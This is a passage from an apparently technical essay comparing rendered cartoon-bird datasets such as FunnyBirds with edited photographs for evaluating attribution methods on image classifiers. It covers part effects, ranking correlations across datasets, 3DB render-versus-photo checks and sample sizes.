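| Edited photograph without the beak | 8.2 |
| Original with only the beak region from the edited photograph | 9.0 |

The plain comparison gives a beak effect of 3.8. The empty edit lowers the logit by 0.6, so the editor's traces may account for that much of the effect, leaving 3.2. With the pasted image, 3.0 of the 3.8 comes from the beak region and 0.8 from changes elsewhere. The two corrected values, 3.2 and 3.0, are close, and a careful report would give both. Pasting can create a visible seam, and it restores the beak's shadow or reflection if one lies outside the region.

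An empty edit may miss traces that appear only where the editing model fills a gap. A researcher can test for such traces by having the model redraw a patch of plain sky the size of the beak. If several of these edits lower the logit by up to 1.0, a drop of 0.8 after removing the beak is weak evidence that the classifier relies on the beak. Wang and Lu exclude pairs with failed removals, substantial changes elsewhere or conspicuous artefacts, but a classifier may also react to traces that no reviewer would notice.

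The researcher should choose the edits before running the classifier. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) describe how a search for the smallest change that flips a prediction can end in an adversarial example, an image with tiny changes that alter the network's prediction but mean nothing to a person. A fixed instruction to remove the beak doesn't involve such a search, but generating ten versions and keeping the one that lowers the logit most brings back some of the risk.

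Even a flawlessly edited photograph can be unfamiliar to the classifier. Streets without umbrellas are common, but hardly any photograph shows a bird without a beak. As in FunnyBirds, a researcher could add incomplete birds to the training data, but the edits would have to be equally common in all classes. Otherwise, the classifier could learn to recognise a class by the traces that editing leaves.

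Rejecting failed edits can also exclude some objects from a dataset. In synCOCO, reviewers rejected every pair in which Flux2 was supposed to remove a computer mouse, so the dataset can't be used to measure how networks respond to that object. A set of bird photographs could similarly lose all its edits of small parts such as eyes and beaks. Wang and Lu keep only pairs in which removing the cue lowers the logit by at least a set amount. This makes sense for tracing how a cue's influence travels through a network, but averaging the effects in the remaining pairs would overstate how much the cue matters.

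## Choosing between rendered and natural images

Editing a photograph to remove part of an object can leave traces in the image. Rendering the object without that part, such as a bird without its beak, avoids this problem, but people mostly want classifiers to recognise the things shown in photographs, not cartoon birds. Which drawback matters more depends on what a researcher wants to find out.

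### The case for rendered images

Rendered images let a researcher change one factor at a time, which is why Hesse and colleagues compare FunnyBirds to a laboratory experiment. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) argue that natural data rarely allow this without artefacts. They therefore extend the FunnyBirds approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series, and report significant limitations in nine widely used explanation methods. Testing on several kinds of data makes it harder to attribute a method's failure to the cartoon style of the birds.

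Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that determine the label in a dataset from the features that a model uses. The designer of a synthetic dataset knows which features determine the label, but an explanation should match the features the model uses. *XAI-Units* (2025), a set of tests for attribution methods, pairs synthetic datasets with neural networks built by hand, so the designer also knows how the model works. The paper cites the Rashomon effect, meaning that many different models can fit the same data equally well, so the data alone don't show which features a trained model uses. Hand-built networks give the most control but have little in common with the networks people use. FunnyBirds offers less control because it uses ordinary trained networks, so the effect of each part on their output has to be measured.

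The best argument for rendered images is that they make a good minimum test. If a method can't rank the five parts of a cartoon bird by their importance to a network that is almost always right, there is little reason to trust its ranking on a street scene, where nobody can easily check it. This argument assumes that the method is at fault for the failure. Some methods fill gaps with a generative model, and a model trained on photographs might paint realistic feathers onto a cartoon bird. A low score would then only show that the generative model needed different training data.

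### The case for photographs

FunnyBirds leaves out much of what misleads classifiers on photographs. In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) present software that renders nearly photographic scenes and records how a classifier responds to them. They tested a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet photographs by covering objects such as teapots and lemons with the skins of zebras, crocodiles and other animals. Accuracy fell by 90–95% on images that the network had classified correctly before the change, and its new answers usually matched the skin better than the shape. The pitcher was an exception, because the network most often called it a vase whatever its surface. Vases in the training photographs have very varied surfaces, so the network may have had to rely on their shape.

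Backgrounds also affected accuracy. Leclerc and colleagues placed a coffee mug in 408 environments and found that the network recognised it best against skies, fields and mountains, and worst indoors and in cities, even though mugs are common there. The simplest explanation is clutter, since accuracy fell as the number of edges in the background rose. When the mug was in front of a pond, the network's second most frequent prediction was "birdhouse", although the scene contained none.

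In FunnyBirds, the parts have flat colours and the background is unrelated to the species. This can hide a bias in an explanation method. A method that always marks the bird and never the background is nearly always right on FunnyBirds, because the networks hardly use the background. Domeniconi and colleagues point out that some bird species in photographs may appear only against particular backgrounds, such as trees. If removing the tree lowers a classifier's logit by 3 points and removing the beak lowers it by 2, a method that marks only the bird misses the larger effect.

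Hesse and colleagues tried photographic backgrounds and textured parts. They report that the networks learned to ignore these distractions and that the results were "largely unaffected", but they give no numbers. Even with numbers, this would answer only part of the objection. The networks could ignore the backgrounds because they carried no information about the species, but backgrounds in photographs often do. With the released rendering code, a researcher could put trees behind 90% of the birds of one species and 10% of all other birds, train a network on these images and then delete the trees. This would test explanations of a network that relies on context, while the researcher keeps control of the scene.

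Results can also differ between collections of natural images. *Sparks of Explainability*, a 2025 work on explaining large vision models, reports that attribution maps helped people on two datasets but not on ImageNet. On ImageNet, the maps for the two classes being compared highlighted regions that looked more alike, which may be why they didn't help. The work also found that three common faithfulness measures, including deletion and insertion, were poor predictors of how useful a map was to people, so a good score on photographs is not enough to show that an explanation will help anyone.

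### Comparing renderings with real scenes

Leclerc and colleagues checked their renderings by rebuilding the scenes in a real room. They had 3D models of the room and each object. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the ResNet-18 had classified correctly and five that it had misclassified. For each scene, they put the real object in the same position, used a phone app to line up the view and took a photograph.

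In 85% of cases, the network was either right about both the rendering and the photograph or wrong about both. The renderings were chosen so that the network classified half of them correctly, so unrelated photographs would have agreed with them about 50% of the time. Mistakes on the renderings therefore predicted mistakes on real photographs much better than chance. Agreement tended to be higher for objects with simple surfaces, such as the mug, bowl and sandal, than for metal ones, such as the hammer and drill. The team had already adjusted the surfaces by hand, partly because 3D scans don't capture metal and reflections well.

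A faithful rendering of one object may still represent its class badly. On a plain white background, the network recognised the rendered bowl only 17.5% of the time, compared with 84.0% for ImageNet's photographs of bowls. It recognised the rendered baseball 100% of the time, compared with 66.0% for the photographs of baseballs. The 3D model shows a single bowl, while ImageNet has many kinds of bowls in many settings. Since bowls were among the more reliably recognised objects in the real room, the low figure may be due more to the particular bowl and its empty setting than to the quality of the rendering.

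The check is encouraging for tests of classifiers, but it doesn't cover part effects or explanations. If unrealistic lighting lowers the logit equally with and without a part, the error cancels when one logit is subtracted from the other. An unrealistic beak distorts only the image that contains it, so the error stays in the part effect. A direct test would be to render a teapot with and without its lid, photograph the real teapot both ways, and compare how much the logit drops in each case. Repeating this for the parts of several objects would show whether rendered part effects predict real ones.

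### Comparing the rankings on birds and photographs

Hesse and colleagues published single-deletion scores for 19 attribution methods on both FunnyBirds and ImageNet, each time for a ResNet-50. The FunnyBirds score runs from 0 to 1 and the ImageNet score (IDSDS) from −1 to 1, so the table also gives the FunnyBirds scores on the ImageNet scale, doubled and then reduced by 1. SmoothGrad, in the last row, averages the maps of many noisy copies of an image.

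| Method | FunnyBirds, original scale | FunnyBirds, ImageNet scale | FunnyBirds rank | ImageNet score | ImageNet rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, reference of zeros | 0.587 | 0.17 | 1 | 0.196 | 5 |
| RISE | 0.576 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.131 | 7 |
| Integrated Gradients, random-colour reference | 0.562 | 0.12 | 3 | 0.255 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.555 | 0.11 | Joint 5 | 0.236 | Joint 2 |
| Input×Gradient | 0.545 | 0.09 | 10 | 0.070 | 15 |
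| Plain gradients, absolute values | 0.517 | 0.03 | 15 | 0.127 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.479 | −0.04 | 19 | 0.049 | 18 |

The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two rankings, but it works out at about 0.67 for all 19 methods. Methods that do well on the birds therefore tend to do well on the photographs, with many exceptions. The rankings agree most at the bottom, where the signed maps of Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient with SmoothGrad added take the last two places on both datasets.

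The order near the top is much less certain. Seven methods have FunnyBirds scores between 0.549 and 0.562, and retraining the ResNet-50 changed the Integrated Gradients score by 0.022. Most of the order among these seven could be due to chance, and this noise lowers the correlation between the datasets.

FunnyBirds was also a hard test. On the ImageNet scale, the best of the 19 methods reaches only 0.17 on FunnyBirds, compared with 0.255 on the photographs. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because methods rank five parts in FunnyBirds and 16 patches in the photographs. Still, they are evidence against assuming that a method will automatically score better on cartoons than on photographs.

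Domain shift doesn't seem to be the main reason why the ImageNet and FunnyBirds rankings differ. Fine-tuning on deleted patches changed which method came first on ImageNet, but the rankings before and after fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.89. The correlation with the FunnyBirds ranking also barely changed, from about 0.64 before fine-tuning to 0.67 after. Most of the difference must therefore come from something else, such as the images themselves, the use of patches instead of parts, or noise in the scores.

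A single reversal between datasets is hard to interpret. For Integrated Gradients, a reference image of zeros, which Hesse and colleagues call black, works better on FunnyBirds, while random colours work better on ImageNet. They take this as a sign that the best reference depends on the dataset. But the FunnyBirds scores differ by only 0.025, about as much as they change when the network is retrained. The ImageNet result is more secure because five fine-tuning runs gave nearly identical scores. For RISE, zeros work better on both datasets.

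The comparison of networks gives a clearer picture:

- BagNet has the highest overall score on FunnyBirds and the highest correctness score on ImageNet. These are different measures. On correctness alone, RISE on the vision transformer and the corrected ProtoPNet score higher on FunnyBirds. But BagNet and the B-cos network both beat every method on the standard ResNet-50 on both datasets, so this advantage doesn't depend on the cartoon style.
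- Attribution methods also tend to do better on VGG16 than on ResNet-50 in both cases.
- ViT-B/16 falls below ResNet-50 on ImageNet only. On FunnyBirds, four of the five methods with correctness scores on both networks do better on the transformer.

The transformer may score low on ImageNet because missing patches affect its accuracy relatively little, and small effects are harder to rank. After fine-tuning, its accuracy falls by 18 points when the most damaging patch is missing, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. This can't be the whole explanation, because BagNet loses only 13 points and still has the highest score. Testing both networks on photographs with whole parts removed would show whether the reversal comes from the photographs or from the patches.

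FunnyBirds seems better at predicting which methods will do badly on photographs than which will do best. In 2023, Hesse and colleagues went further and wrote that their findings appear to translate well to real data, because many of them matched earlier work. This agreement is weak evidence, since ProtoPNet's low correctness score also matched earlier findings even though a code error had produced it.

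### Recent work on transfer

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test directly whether rankings of explanation methods carry over from rendered to natural images. Domeniconi and colleagues come closest, although they studied measures of explanation quality. They scored ten attribution methods on four networks and checked which measures agreed best with the known answers in two synthetic datasets, FunnyBirds and their own images of shapes. Their new measure, ARCC, combines the ROAD deletion test with checks of whether an attribution map covers too much of the image and whether it stays similar when everything it marks as unimportant is hidden.

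ARCC was the best measure on the shapes, but on FunnyBirds it did no better than ROAD alone once the variation between networks was taken into account, so the result did not fully carry over even from one synthetic dataset to another. Average Drop, a popular measure of how much the class probability falls when only the highlighted regions remain, did worst on both datasets.

Domeniconi and colleagues then used ARCC to compare methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, but they couldn't confirm that it still worked there because they had no correct answers to check it against. As a partial check, they scored maps that were wrong by design. One map set every pixel to 0.5, except for one set to 0 and another set to 1. It scored about as well as real explanations on Average Drop but got low scores on ROAD and ARCC. Researchers can use such maps on any photograph to expose a bad measure, but passing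 this check doesn't show that a measure can rank good explanations. Domeniconi and colleagues acknowledge that their shapes lack the variety of objects and textures in natural scenes.

Gallée and colleagues similarly warn that absolute performance on the artificial nodules in FunnyNodules may not carry over to real data, but they expect comparisons between models to be informative. For example, their concept bottleneck model, which predicts the attributes and then uses them to predict the class, scored 0.498 with 500 training images and 0.952 with 1,800. The other four models already scored at least 0.98 with 500. This difference is a good reason to check how many real scans a concept bottleneck model needs, but that number could be higher or lower than 1,800.

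### Choosing by the claim to be tested

Hesse and colleagues recommend testing new explanation methods on both FunnyBirds and natural images, for example with Quantus, a toolkit of evaluation measures. Their 2024 paper adds that each test measures something slightly different, so using several gives a more detailed picture. The claim being tested determines which test to start with and which one is essential.

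**Is the explanation method correct at all?** Rendered images are the best place to start because they provide measured part effects with the fewest competing explanations. For example, Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad scored 0.479 on the FunnyBirds ResNet-50, about the same as a random order. A researcher should first check the code and the interface function. If both are sound, this one network is enough to refute the claim that the method ranks parts by their effect on the logit of any suitable network, although the method may still work on others. Its ImageNet score of 0.049 is also close to chance. Without SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients scored 0.587, which is better than chance but not enough to recommend it for photographs.

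**Does the method rank parts well on natural images?** Testing this requires natural images. IDSDS is the more convenient test, but it ranks square patches, so a claim about beaks and wings also needs photographs with those parts removed. Suppose a researcher compares Grad-CAM with Integrated Gradients on 300 bird photographs. An editing model removes the beak, the wings and the tail in turn, and reviewers reject failed edits. With three parts and no ties, the rank correlation for one photograph can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so the researcher must average over many photographs.

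If the averages are 0.45 for Grad-CAM and 0.40 for Integrated Gradients, the difference is 0.05. Suppose this difference has a standard deviation of 0.7 from one photograph to the next. Its standard error is

$$\frac{0.7}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.04,$$

which gives a 95% confidence interval from about −0.03 to 0.13. The test therefore hasn't shown which method is better. With 1,200 photographs and the same averages, the interval would run from about 0.01 to 0.09, which would favour Grad-CAM slightly. Editing and reviewing so many photographs takes a lot of work, so it makes sense to use rendered birds first to eliminate methods that rank parts no better than chance.

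To learn what a particular deployed model relies on, the researcher has to test that model, with its weights unchanged, on the kinds of images it receives in use. Realistic renderings can help identify a possible weakness, which the researcher can then confirm with photographs.

For example, Leclerc and colleagues noticed that their ResNet-18 recognised a mug less often when the inside was visible. Mugs in ImageNet usually contain coffee, so they suspected that the network relied partly on the contents. To test this, they rendered the same mug with different mixtures of water, milk and coffee, using only views that showed the inside. The network's prediction was the same for every mixture in only 20.7% of the views. It was most likely to predict "coffee mug" when the mug contained coffee, while adding water shifted the predictions towards "bucket" and adding milk shifted them towards "cup"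 or "pill bottle". One author went from the hypothesis to this result in less than a day.

To confirm the result for a deployed classifier, someone could photograph a real mug empty and then filled with coffee, keeping the camera and lighting fixed. This would not require an editing model or retraining. Repeating it with different mugs and rooms would show how general the effect is.
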